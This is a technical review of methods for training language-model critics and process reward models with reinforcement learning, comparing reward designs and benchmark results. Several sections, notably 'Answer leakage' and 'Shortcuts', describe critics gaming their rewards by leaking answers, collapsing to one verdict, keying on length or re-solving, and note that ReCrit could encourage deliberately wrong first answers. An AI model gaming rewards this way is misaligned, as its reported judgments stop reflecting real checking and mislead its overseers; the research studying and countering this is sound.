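| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| SFT | 51.8%, 67.6% | 78.8%, 79.4% | 59.5%, 68.7% |
| Refinement reward only (Xie and colleagues' method) | 53.9%, 71.4% | 81.4%, 83.4% | 65.0%, 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4%, 85.2% | 87.7%, 90.4% | 65.8%, 78.1% |

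Here too, training on the refinement reward alone slightly improved verdict accuracy. The critic seems to learn judgment from this reward, but slowly and unevenly.

The researchers also removed parts of the method, using 3B models on MATH:

| Training | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Refinement reward only | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
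| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or drift penalty in stage II | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Stage I alone gives much better verdicts than the refinement reward alone but slightly fewer right answers, which again shows that the two are only loosely connected. Most of the benefit seems to come from using both rewards, since starting directly with stage II lowers the result by only one point, and that version may have had half as many updates. The verdict reward contributes 1.7 of the 4.4 points gained after SFT, which is less than in RefCritic, though the solvers, tests and training lengths all differ.

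A second pass through both stages raised accuracy to 51.0%. When a program identified the wrong solutions for the critics, so that only their comments mattered, Critique-RL's critics still helped the solver more than other critics did. Evidently they had learned to give better advice as well as to judge solutions more accurately.

An alternative to training a critic is to train the solver directly. On MATH, the 7B solver reached 49.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.5% with SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself. Critique-RL reached 58.4%, only 1.9 points above SCoRe, but its critic can be paired with other solvers. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the solver, the 7B critic raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%.

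The 7B critic also helped on problems from outside its training sets. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, while the critic trained only on refinement raised it to 85.1%. On TheoremQA, which has university-level questions, it raised accuracy from 19.4% to 21.4%, and the two critics performed about equally.

The researchers also adapted the method to summaries of news articles, which have no answer to check. A separate reward model scored each summary, and the critic earned its verdict reward by predicting the score. Revision raised the average score from 19.69 to 20.81 with the trained critic, and to 19.94 with an untrained one. The higher scores mean better summaries only if the reward model scores summaries accurately, which the experiment doesn't test.

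### Sampled corrections in a self-critical model

Bao, Yu and colleagues train one model to solve problems, critique its solutions and correct them (*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, ACL 2025). They had noticed that a model trained on critiques of its own earlier solutions became better at judging those than its current ones. Their method, SCOP, therefore has the model critique fresh solutions throughout training.

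After each critique, the model writes m corrections, eight in the main setting, of which k are right. The critique's reward is k/m + h, where h is again a reward for the verdict. It is −1 if the critique rejects a right solution or approves a wrong one, and in the final setting +1 otherwise. A critique that correctly rejects the cosine solution and leads to six right corrections out of eight earns 1.75, the same as critique A earned under RefCritic's formula.

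On four math tests, the full method averaged 78.4% with a Qwen2.5-7B model and 68.8% with a DeepSeek-Math-7B model, compared with 73.2% and 64.2% without the critique reward. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the sampled corrections from the effect of h. But h clearly matters, because widening the gap between its two values from 1 to 2 raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

With SCOP, the Qwen model's corrections fixed 11.7% of all answers and spoiled 6.4%. Both figures were higher than for any of the four methods the researchers compared with SCOP, so SCOP didn't make the model cautious.

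### ReCrit: rewarding the change from first to revised answer

A solver that gives up right answers under criticism will waste even good critiques. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train the model that receives criticism instead of the one that writes it. The model answers a science question, then gets a stock message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses agreement. It must decide whether to change its answer, and earns:

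| First answer | Revised answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +1 |
| right | right | +0.6 |
| right | wrong | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |

The messages contain no information about the question, and their tone doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model can't do well by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

Each training group contains different first answers to one question, so ReCrit's reward differs from a final-answer reward by more than a constant. If every revised answer in a group is right, a final-answer reward gives no signal, but ReCrit still rewards corrections more than answers that were right from the start. This could encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose and then correct itself. Xu, Zhou and colleagues reduce that risk by putting most of the training weight on the response to criticism.

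On three sets of science questions, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4B model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9B model. Rewarding only the final answer left the 9B model at 45.0%. Rewarding the change raised it to 50.1%, and tuning the weights raised it to 53.0%. The last 2.6 points, to 55.6%, came from a separate model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one, so they aren't evidence for the reward.

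That extra model also increased good revisions, but it increased bad ones by a larger proportion. Before it was added, the trained 9B model corrected 8.1% of answers and spoiled 1.7%. Afterward, it corrected 13.5% and spoiled 4.6%. The untrained model corrected 2.8% and spoiled 2.7%.

### Improvements the critique didn't cause

A revised answer can be right even if the critique was useless, because the solver gets a second attempt. In *Critique-RL*, a reasoning model solved 21.6% of the TheoremQA questions at first and 29.8% after reading critiques from the SFT critic, whose verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time. Critique-RL's own critic was right 51.1% of the time, but the solver's accuracy with it reached only 30.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from answering again.

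The natural control is to let the solver try again without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for AI agents, makes this comparison with equal computation and finds that critiques add a substantial gain over retrying alone. *Critique-RL* offers a partial check for mathematics. Its solver scored 58.4% on MATH with one answer, one critique and one revision, compared with 56.8% for a vote over 12 answers from a solver trained with reinforcement learning.

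Other projects check the critique as well as the result. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is right and the critique meets written criteria, since vague or irrelevant critiques can precede a right answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver follows it, and the response improves on that point.

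Good critiques can also go unrewarded because the solver doesn't use them. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares two ways of organizing a team of models to solve math problems. In one replication, only 9.2% of the useful critiques from the more precise reviewer (precision 0.881) were taken up, compared with 74.2% for the other (0.722). A refinement reward therefore measures how well a critic works with a particular solver, and critiques that suit one solver may not suit another.

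### Answer leakage

A critic can most reliably get a refinement reward by solving the problem and telling the solver the answer, which is called answer leakage. For the cosine problem, the critique "the answer is 152" would receive as much reward as a careful explanation of the sign error, and perhaps more, since the solver only has to copy it. The accuracy of the revised solutions then measures how well the critic solves problems.

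A critique can leak the answer even when the model that wrote it wasn't trained with a refinement reward. Yang and colleagues compared their critic, DeepCritic, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model without critic training. They told the distilled model to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the solution and produced the right answer. With its critiques, a 7B solver's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.0% to 80.0%. With DeepCritic's, it rose to 77.2%. Yang and colleagues list the distilled model's results separately as "answer leakage" because they depend so much on that model's own ability to solve the problems.

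Leakage is easy to overlook in a critique that is otherwise good. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples of success, the critique correctly identifies an extra factor of x in a solution, then gives the corrected formula and the correct answer, 10 instead of 12. The explanation is sound, but the solver doesn't need it to get the right answer.

Tang and colleagues' prompt tells RefCritic not to solve the problem and ends with "Do not expose any answer!" They also use rules to filter the SFT data, removing critiques that might leak the solution. In their formula, the solver receives only the critic's suggestions, so an answer that appears in the critic's reasoning doesn't reach it. But the reward includes no penalty for leakage, and they don't report how often the critic reveals answers after reinforcement learning.

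Researchers have built stricter checks for leaked answers in other kinds of help. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage of feedback that reveals the right answer. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives a separate language model the right answer and a hint, and asks whether the hint states that answer or an equivalent expression. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions and builds the check into the reward. A judge model measures how predictable the right answer is before and after the rewriting, and a large increase lowers the reward.

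These checks are difficult to apply to critiques, because a good correction often makes the answer obvious. In the cosine solution, the proper repair of step 2 is cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, which contains the answer. A filter that looks for "152" would remove this correction, and a penalty on predictability might lower its reward. A critique that gives only the rule cos θ = cos(360° − θ) would pass the filter but could still be penalized, since the solver has just one subtraction left.

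## How step judgments improve when only the verdict is rewarded

Fan and colleagues tested the verdict-agreement reward in its simplest form. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), gives no reward for format, revisions or step labels. The critics start as ordinary open models that have not been fine-tuned on critiques.

A model asked to judge an answer often checks the steps first. In one example, the problem is to evaluate 0 raised to the power 5^6431564, which is 0. The solution answers 1, arguing that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct identified that the solution had confused the base with the exponent, and rejected the answer for that reason. TIPS is meant to make such checks more common.

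The prompt tells the critic to look for the point where the solution becomes invalid before it labels the steps and the final answer. Training consisted of one pass through 3,200 labeled solutions, in 100 batches. Fan and colleagues tried two versions of the same 4B model, one of which ("Thinking") its developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Their average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

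| Critic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

The best trained PRM in their comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

The thinking model's starting score is oddly low, given that it could already solve 80% of the AIME 2026 problems and chose among eight solutions almost as well before training as after. Some of its 24.9-point gain may therefore come from learning to report errors in the required way, rather than from getting better at finding them.

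### Learning from outcome labels without written reasoning

Two older methods also learn step scores from outcome labels, but their models output only numbers. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) first train a scorer to predict, after each step, whether the whole solution will end in the right answer. If the score falls by at least half from one step to the next, they treat the drop as the first error and label everything after it wrong. They then train a second scorer on these labels.

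Two invented scorers show what can go wrong with the cosine solution, where the error is in step 2:

| Scorer | Scores after steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | First drop of at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the wrong sign | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | step 2 |
| Doubts only the final answer | 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.10 | step 4 |

Both scorers end up correctly predicting a wrong answer, but only the first finds the error. *AutoPSV* tests error detection only on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equation have different values. With the threshold at one half, the method found 90% of these errors, and 85% of the errors it reported were real. ProcessBench also counts invalid deductions and missing justifications as errors, and these are harder to detect.

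The other method is ImplicitPRM, from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They train a language model so that, compared with a fixed reference model, it gives more probability to right solutions and less to wrong ones. The score of a step is

β log(p / p_ref)

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the text of the step, and β is a constant, set to 0.05. If the trained model finds step 2 of the cosine solution ten times less probable than the reference model does, the step scores 0.05 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.12. The step scores add up to the score of the whole solution, so training on outcome labels also determines the step scores.

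Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after a step equals a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would receive. This is like a Monte Carlo estimate without the sampling, and it has the same weakness, because it measures how likely a step is to lead to success rather than whether the step is valid. The equation also holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it can't guarantee that the step scores are accurate. Yuan and colleagues tested how well the method picks the best of many solutions, which doesn't require finding the error.

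Fan and colleagues retrained both methods from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, along with a PRM trained on SCAN's Monte Carlo labels:

| Method | Training labels | Written reasoning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | 3,200 outcome labels | no | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcome labels | no | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 outcome labels | no | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcome labels | no | 45.3 |
| SCAN | Monte Carlo step labels | no | 61.7 |
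| Prompting only | none | yes | 63.8 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | yes | 77.7 |

TIPS beats the better AutoPSV result by 32.4 points using a sixtieth of the data. But the untrained model already beats that result by 18.5 points when it reasons in writing, so TIPS training accounts for the remaining 13.9 points.

Uesato and colleagues found that a scorer without written reasoning can still learn something about steps from outcome labels. Their scorer, which was much like AutoPSV's first one, agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels 77% of the time. They suspected that the model could recognize a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer internally, and noted that wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. AutoPSV's results fit the idea that such a scorer needs steps it can judge without working through them. With 197,000 examples,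 AutoPSV scored 63.6 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench but only about 34 on each of the two Olympiad parts.

### Why the reward can favor careful checking

Suppose a critic checks a solution carefully in half of its critiques and skims it in the other half. The careful critiques reach the right verdict 90% of the time and the skimming ones 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.75, so a careful critique has an average advantage of about +0.15 and a skimming one about −0.15. In a single group, the wrong critiques may earn the reward, as the false complaint about step 1 of the cosine solution did, but over thousands of solutions careful checking becomes more common.

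Rewarding the verdict alone improves step judgments only if the critic already checks steps carefully some of the time and doing so makes its verdicts more accurate. For example, if careful checking and skimming both give the right verdict 90% of the time, the reward favors neither. If solving the problem from scratch and comparing answers is right 95% of the time, the reward favors that method over checking the steps.

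The reliance on existing ability is easier to see in a model with explicit probabilities. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a scorer on both human step labels and outcome labels. For each step, it estimates the probabilities that the step breaks a valid solution and that it repairs an invalid one. When a solution has a wrong answer, training typically raises the break probabilities. Other things being equal, it changes them most for steps with intermediate break probabilities, and hardly at all for steps where the probability is near zero. An outcome label alone therefore mainly affects steps that the scorer already rates as doubtful. The human step labels help ensure that these are the steps with errors. TIPS has no such labels, so it depends more on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts kept improving while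 step judgments improved briefly and then got worse.

### A lower bound on what the reasoning reveals

Fan and colleagues support their method with a result from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. If the probability of "yes" is p, the uncertainty is

H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

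The argument uses these quantities:

- D is the outcome label and Y is the full set of correct step labels.
- R is what the model has extracted from the problem and solution before it starts to reason.
- Z is the reasoning text.
- P_e is the share of verdicts that are wrong.

Before the critic reasons, the uncertainty about the outcome is H(D|R), read as "the uncertainty about D given R". The critic derives its verdict from R and Z. Anyone who knows the verdict can recover the outcome by learning whether the verdict is mistaken, and the uncertainty about that is H_b(P_e). So after the reasoning, at most H_b(P_e) bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain. The reasoning must have supplied the difference:

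information about the outcome ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e)

The next step connects the outcome to the steps. Even someone who knew every correct step label might be unsure about the final answer, for instance because a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. This remaining uncertainty is H(D|Y,R). It limits how much the reasoning can reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about the steps. Subtracting it gives the bound:

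information about the steps ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R)

Suppose there are 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the outcome before the critic reasons, knowing the step labels would reduce this to 0.2 bits, and 10% of verdicts are wrong. The binary entropy H_b(0.1) is 0.469 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.9 − 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.231 bits of information about the steps. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the minimum rises to 0.414 bits. If 20% are wrong, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

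Each term corresponds to a way the method can fail. The first term is small if the model can guess the outcome without reasoning, the second is large if training doesn't make the verdicts accurate, and the third is large if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to express what it needs as sound step-by-step reasoning.

### How little the bound guarantees

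The outcome is either yes or no, so H(D|R) is at most one bit, and the bound cannot guarantee more than that. Finding the first error in a solution with n steps means choosing among n + 1 possibilities, including "no error". If all are equally likely, this takes log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 2.6 for the five-step cosine solution and 3.5 for a ten-step one.

A critic can also satisfy the bound without examining any step. If its verdicts are never wrong, the bound reduces to H(D|R) − H(D|Y,R), which is the information the outcome label contains about the steps, given R. A critique consisting only of "I get 152, not 28, so the solution is wrong" would supply that information. It rules out the pattern in which every step is right, but it doesn't help to find the error.

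The third term may also be larger than Fan and colleagues assume. They expect it to be small in mathematics because the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, but 521 of the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with right answers contain an error. Knowing only whether a solution contains an error leaves about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Knowing which steps are wrong would reduce this by an unknown amount. If the term were 0.51 and 10% of verdicts were wrong, the bound would guarantee at most 1 − 0.469 − 0.51 ≈ 0.02 bits. The term is probably smaller for the easier problems that TIPS uses for training.

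A subtler difficulty is that the argument requires R to be a summary that has lost some of the relevant information, whereas a language model can look back at the full text while it reasons. The problem and the solution together determine whether the answer is right, and entropy doesn't account for how hard that is to work out, so H(D|R) would be zero if R preserved the full text.

Finally, the bound applies to the critic's reasoning text, but ProcessBench scores the labels that the critic prints afterward. A critic could locate the error while reasoning and then print the wrong step number. The bound connects accurate verdicts to information about the steps under certain conditions, but only experiments can show that training improves error location.

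### Removing the written reasoning

To test whether the reasoning matters, Fan and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that printed only the labels:

| | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Gain in F1 | 13.9 | 0.7 |
| Gain in verdict accuracy | 17.6 | −5.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 1,829 | 48 |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 0.002 |

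The version without reasoning hardly improved at finding errors. But its verdicts didn't improve either, so the experiment can't show what happens to step labels when verdicts improve without reasoning.

The last row suggests why the version without reasoning learned so little. Entropy here measures how much the critic's wording varies between attempts. At 0.002, nearly all the critiques of a given solution would have been identical, which leaves GRPO with almost nothing to reinforce. Written reasoning may help partly because it makes the attempts differ, apart from any checking it contains. A fairer comparison would have made the critiques without reasoning more varied, for instance by sampling at a higher temperature.

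AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM partly fill this gap, because they learn from every labeled solution and don't need varied attempts. They were still poor at locating errors even with 197,000 examples, which supports the view that written reasoning itself matters.

### Is the critic just a better solver?

Training on verdicts might simply make the model better at mathematics. To check this, Fan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems, using ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. They also tested GooseReason-4B-Instruct, which NVIDIA's *Nemotron Research GooseReason 4B Instruct* model card lists as a descendant of the same model. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts at the problems of two 2026 competitions, then the ProcessBench score:

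| Model | AIME | HMMT | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
| TIPS | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 33.3% | 72.7 |

TIPS raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points without making the model better at solving problems. The thinking model shows the same pattern, gaining 24.9 points on ProcessBench but only 0.8 on AIME and 1.6 on HMMT, so better problem-solving can't explain ProcessBench gains this large.

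The copy trained to solve problems is a weaker control than it appears because it barely became a better solver. Its AIME score rose by 2.5 points, or three of 120 attempts, and its HMMT score fell. Its unchanged ProcessBench score is therefore little evidence of how better solving would affect a critic.

GooseReason became a better solver, at least on AIME, and gained 8.9 points on ProcessBench without being rewarded for verdicts. Its training may explain the gain. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) hid several important steps in written solutions and had the model choose the missing passage from a list that included plausible but wrong alternatives. When the list had only three options, another model they tested tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out what was missing. They settled on nine options to discourage this, but the task still gives practice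 in telling valid steps from invalid ones. GooseReason also trained on ordinary mathematics, programming and science problems, so the cause of its gain is unclear, but the gain shows that step judgments can improve without either step labels or rewards for verdicts.

### Do the explanations make sense?

A critic can locate the first error in a solution but explain it incorrectly. Fan and colleagues had two annotators with doctoral-level training read the instruct critic's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions, 15 from each subset. The critic located the first error in 47 solutions (78%) and also explained it correctly in 38 (63% of all 60). In the other nine of those 47, its explanation was wrong or inadequate.

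The 38 sound explanations are good evidence that the critic does more than detect wrong answers, because knowing the right answer rarely reveals which step went wrong and why. But the annotators didn't read any critiques from the untrained model, so we can't tell from their review whether training improved the explanations. With only 60 cases, the true share of sound explanations could be 12 percentage points higher or lower.

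### A task with exact step labels

If a program can label every step, there is no dispute about what counts as an error. *RL Tango*, by Zha and colleagues, uses a simple task of this kind, in which the solver joins the last letters of a list of words. For "river, stone, cloud", the steps give r, e and d, and the answer is "red". If the solver takes n from "stone", a program can identify the second step as wrong.

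The solver and critic were both 1.5B models. They first learned the format through a few dozen updates of supervised fine-tuning on lists of two to four words. Reinforcement learning then used lists of up to ten words, and the test used lists of up to twelve. The critic again received no reward for its step labels, but its F1 on individual steps rose steadily along with its F1 on verdicts.

When Zha and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, the critic's gains soon leveled off. They attribute this to the fixed solver repeatedly producing the same kinds of solution. TIPS also uses a fixed collection of solutions, but its critics made large gains in just 100 batches.

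The letter task suits the method unusually well. A wrong letter almost always makes the answer wrong, so the outcome depends closely on the steps. Solving the problem is also nearly the same as checking the steps, because a critic that works out the answer has to find each letter and can compare it with the solver's. In harder mathematics, a critic can find the answer by a different method and learn nothing about the solver's mistake. The initial fine-tuning may also have included correct step labels, in which case reinforcement learning improved a skill the critic had already begun to learn from examples.

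### Weaker gains on agent tasks

Fan and colleagues also applied TIPS to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as search engines. They tested it on *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. A step gets +1 if it advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1 until the agent corrects it. Two experts labeled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

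The critics trained on 2,905 other runs, again with rewards only for the verdict on the whole run. The table shows how often they found the first error, before and after training:

| Critic | HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | GAIA (web research) | BFCL (tool use) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 57.2% → 58.0% | 35.6% → 38.0% | 34.8% → 35.6% | 42.4% → 48.4% | 42.5% → 45.0% |
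| 4B Thinking | 60.4% → 61.2% | 33.6% → 41.2% | 37.2% → 43.6% | 43.6% → 50.4% | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| 8B Thinking | 56.8% → 53.6% | 31.6% → 48.8% | 30.8% → 32.4% | 46.8% → 49.2% | 41.5% → 46.0% |

Every average rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but the gains were much smaller than in mathematics and very uneven. Each of the four parts contains 250 runs, so a gain of 0.8 points represents just two runs.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to a looser connection between an agent's steps and its outcomes. When an agent fails because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, there may be no single step that is clearly wrong. An agent can also recover from mistakes. The *AgentProcessBench* annotators marked 14% of the steps in successful HotPotQA runs as wrong.

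This explanation is plausible, but the step counts don't establish it. Mathematical solutions also often reach the right answer despite an error, as 31% of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench do. Another reason the agent labels are difficult is that models have trouble telling a harmless exploratory step from a wrong one. Rewarding the final verdict does little to teach a critic that distinction, because an agent can succeed after either kind of step.

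## Shortcuts: constant verdicts, re-solving and ungrounded step labels

A verdict-agreement reward reinforces any method that produces correct verdicts, so a critic can earn the full reward without checking any steps. It can instead learn that most solutions in its training set are wrong, that wrong solutions tend to look a certain way, or that it can solve the problem itself and compare answers.

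### Always giving the same verdict

If 90% of the training solutions are wrong, a critic that always answers "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.9. A critic that judges each solution with 80% accuracy earns only 0.8, so it would earn more by always answering "wrong". This incentive is strongest early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

A critic that has collapsed in this way rarely recovers, because GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every verdict is the same.

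Tango's critic collapsed to "incorrect" early in training, which also made its step rewards useless to the solver. To give the rarer kind of solution more influence, Zha and colleagues multiply each critique's advantage by a weight c that depends on the solution's outcome label:

A = c × (r − m) / s, with c proportional to 1/√N

As before, r is the reward, and m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. N is the number of solutions with the same outcome label. The training program smooths c over successive batches.

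Suppose a batch has 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones. Each right solution gets three times the weight of a wrong one, since √90/√10 = 3. The wrong solutions together then have three times the weight of the right ones, instead of nine times. This weakens the incentive to always answer "wrong" but doesn't remove it. In effect, the critic trains on a set that is 75% wrong, so one that judges 80% of solutions correctly now does better by using its judgment than by giving the same verdict every time.

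Yang, Guo and colleagues trained their Mirror-Critique critic on a set in which only 75% of the solutions were wrong, but it still soon answered "False" to nearly everything, even though supervised fine-tuning had already taught it to write critiques. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. Tango's weaker correction may have been enough because its solver was improving, which made the batches more balanced.

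A collapse to a constant verdict is easy to miss in the average reward, which stays at 0.75 or 0.9. It is obvious when accuracy is measured separately for right and wrong solutions, because one of the two accuracies falls to zero.

### What balancing leaves in place

With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a critic that always gives the same verdict earns only 0.5. But right and wrong solutions can still differ in ways that a critic can recognize, such as length. Suppose 400 of 500 wrong solutions are longer than a page, but only 100 of 500 right ones are. A critic that rejects long solutions and accepts short ones earns 0.8. Choosing one right and one wrong solution to each problem, as Tang and colleagues did for RefCritic, prevents the critic from using the problem's difficulty as a cue, but the critic can still use the solution's length.

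Balance also isn't enough if one verdict is easier to get rewarded for. Suppose the reward for rejecting a solution requires the exact first-error index, which the critic finds half the time. If the critic estimates a 60% chance that a solution is wrong, rejecting it earns 0.3 on average and accepting it earns 0.4. The critic then gets more reward by accepting a solution that is probably wrong.

*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) uses a reward designed to avoid this bias. The critic gets 0.8 for accepting a correct solution. For rejecting a wrong one, it gets 0.6, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the step it quotes matches the first error. The training set had 5,760 solutions, half of them correct, and a large PRM labeled the first errors.

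Their critics nevertheless became far too strict under ordinary GRPO. Training cut the share of wrong solutions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct accepted from 52% to 8%, but raised the share of right solutions it rejected from 18% to 43%. The reward may be partly responsible, because a critic that expects to quote the error exactly should reject any solution with more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. It can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels much of the difference in size between the two rewards, and a variant of GRPO without this division was less strict with two of the three models they trained.

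### Familiar and fluent solutions

Tian and colleagues blame a preference for familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The perplexity of a solution is 2 if the model gives each token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each token a probability of one quarter. A solution with low perplexity resembles what the critic would have written.

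To isolate this effect, they collected solutions to MATH problems from three solvers and kept only cases in which all three had reached the same final answer. That left 630 solutions from each solver, half right and half wrong. The table shows how much more lenient than strict each critic was, measured as the percentage of wrong solutions it accepted minus the percentage of right solutions it rejected:

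| Untrained critic | Qwen's solutions | Llama's solutions | Mistral's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 35 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 18 | −30 |
| Mistral-7B | 87 | 81 | 86 |

Only Qwen is clearly most lenient toward its own solutions, although the paper reports this for all three critics. Llama treats Qwen's solutions almost the same as its own, and Mistral accepts nearly everything. There is better evidence that the critics' strictness varies with perplexity. When the researchers sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, all three critics became stricter as perplexity rose. Some of this added strictness may be justified, since clumsy text may also contain more mistakes.

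Their remedy gives more weight to verdicts that go against the preference. The advantage of each critique is multiplied by

w = p / p̄ if the critique accepts the solution, and w = p̄ / p if it rejects it

where p is the solution's perplexity and p̄ is the average perplexity of the solutions in the batch with the same outcome label and the same verdict. Suppose p̄ is 2. Accepting a right solution with a perplexity of 4 then counts double, and so does rejecting a wrong solution with a perplexity of 1. But the formula also halves the penalty for accepting that fluent wrong solution, which is the very mistake it is meant to prevent. The method works by rewarding unusual judgments more, not by punishing the usual mistakes more.

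A second change averages the training objective separately over right and wrong solutions, so that both kinds count equally. These are the results for the Qwen critic:

| Training | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Mistral's right solutions rejected | Qwen's right solutions rejected | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 18% | 31% | 6% | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 8% | 43% | 55% | 35% | 38.0 |
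| Perplexity-aware GRPO | 12% | 29% | 34% | 25% | 42.2 |

The fourth and fifth columns measure the bias most directly, because the answers in them are identical. Ordinary GRPO left a gap of 20 points between Mistral's right solutions and Qwen's, and the new method reduced it to 9. For wrong solutions, the gap between the two solvers was about 9 points with either method.

ProcessBench F1 also rose from 38.9 with ordinary GRPO to 42.6 for the Llama critic, but only from 27.1 to 28.5 for the Mistral critic. These scores may be slightly inflated, since Tian and colleagues used the test sets to choose which version of each critic to report. The training and test solutions for their own benchmark also came from the same three solvers, so it doesn't show whether the bias would return with a new solver.

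*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar leniency in tests of 37 models on nine sets of problems. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The researchers also calculated how much a solver would gain from resampling until the critic accepted a solution. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own work, and it shrank as the solver's and critic's solutions became more alike.

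Shared style is only one possible reason. Models from the same family may also share misconceptions, so the critic makes the same mistake as the solver. A model that already checks its work while solving also has fewer errors left to find. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

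Fluent mistakes are also harder to catch when a stronger model makes them. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. The two Qwen models are related, which may exaggerate the difference, but nearly all the critics showed the same pattern.

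PRMs that output scores don't seem to depend on style in any simple way. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two of them reliably ignored changes in wording, but each missed serious logical errors. One didn't penalize solutions to a different question, and the other didn't penalize invented reasoning. The paper suggests that both mainly recognize text that sounds like reasoning.

### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

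A critic can imitate the answer check by solving the problem itself and comparing the solver's answer with its own instead of the reference answer. Suppose it solves 80% of the problems, and when it fails, it reaches the solver's wrong answer one time in ten. It then accepts 80% of right solutions and rejects 98% of wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.89 on balanced data. The reward will favor checking the steps only if doing so earns a higher average.

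A critic of this kind would reject many right solutions to hard problems, because it often gets the answers to those problems wrong itself. It would still reject most wrong solutions, because two wrong answers seldom agree. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 15 models prompted to act as critics. The models accepted more right solutions as the problems became easier, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend.

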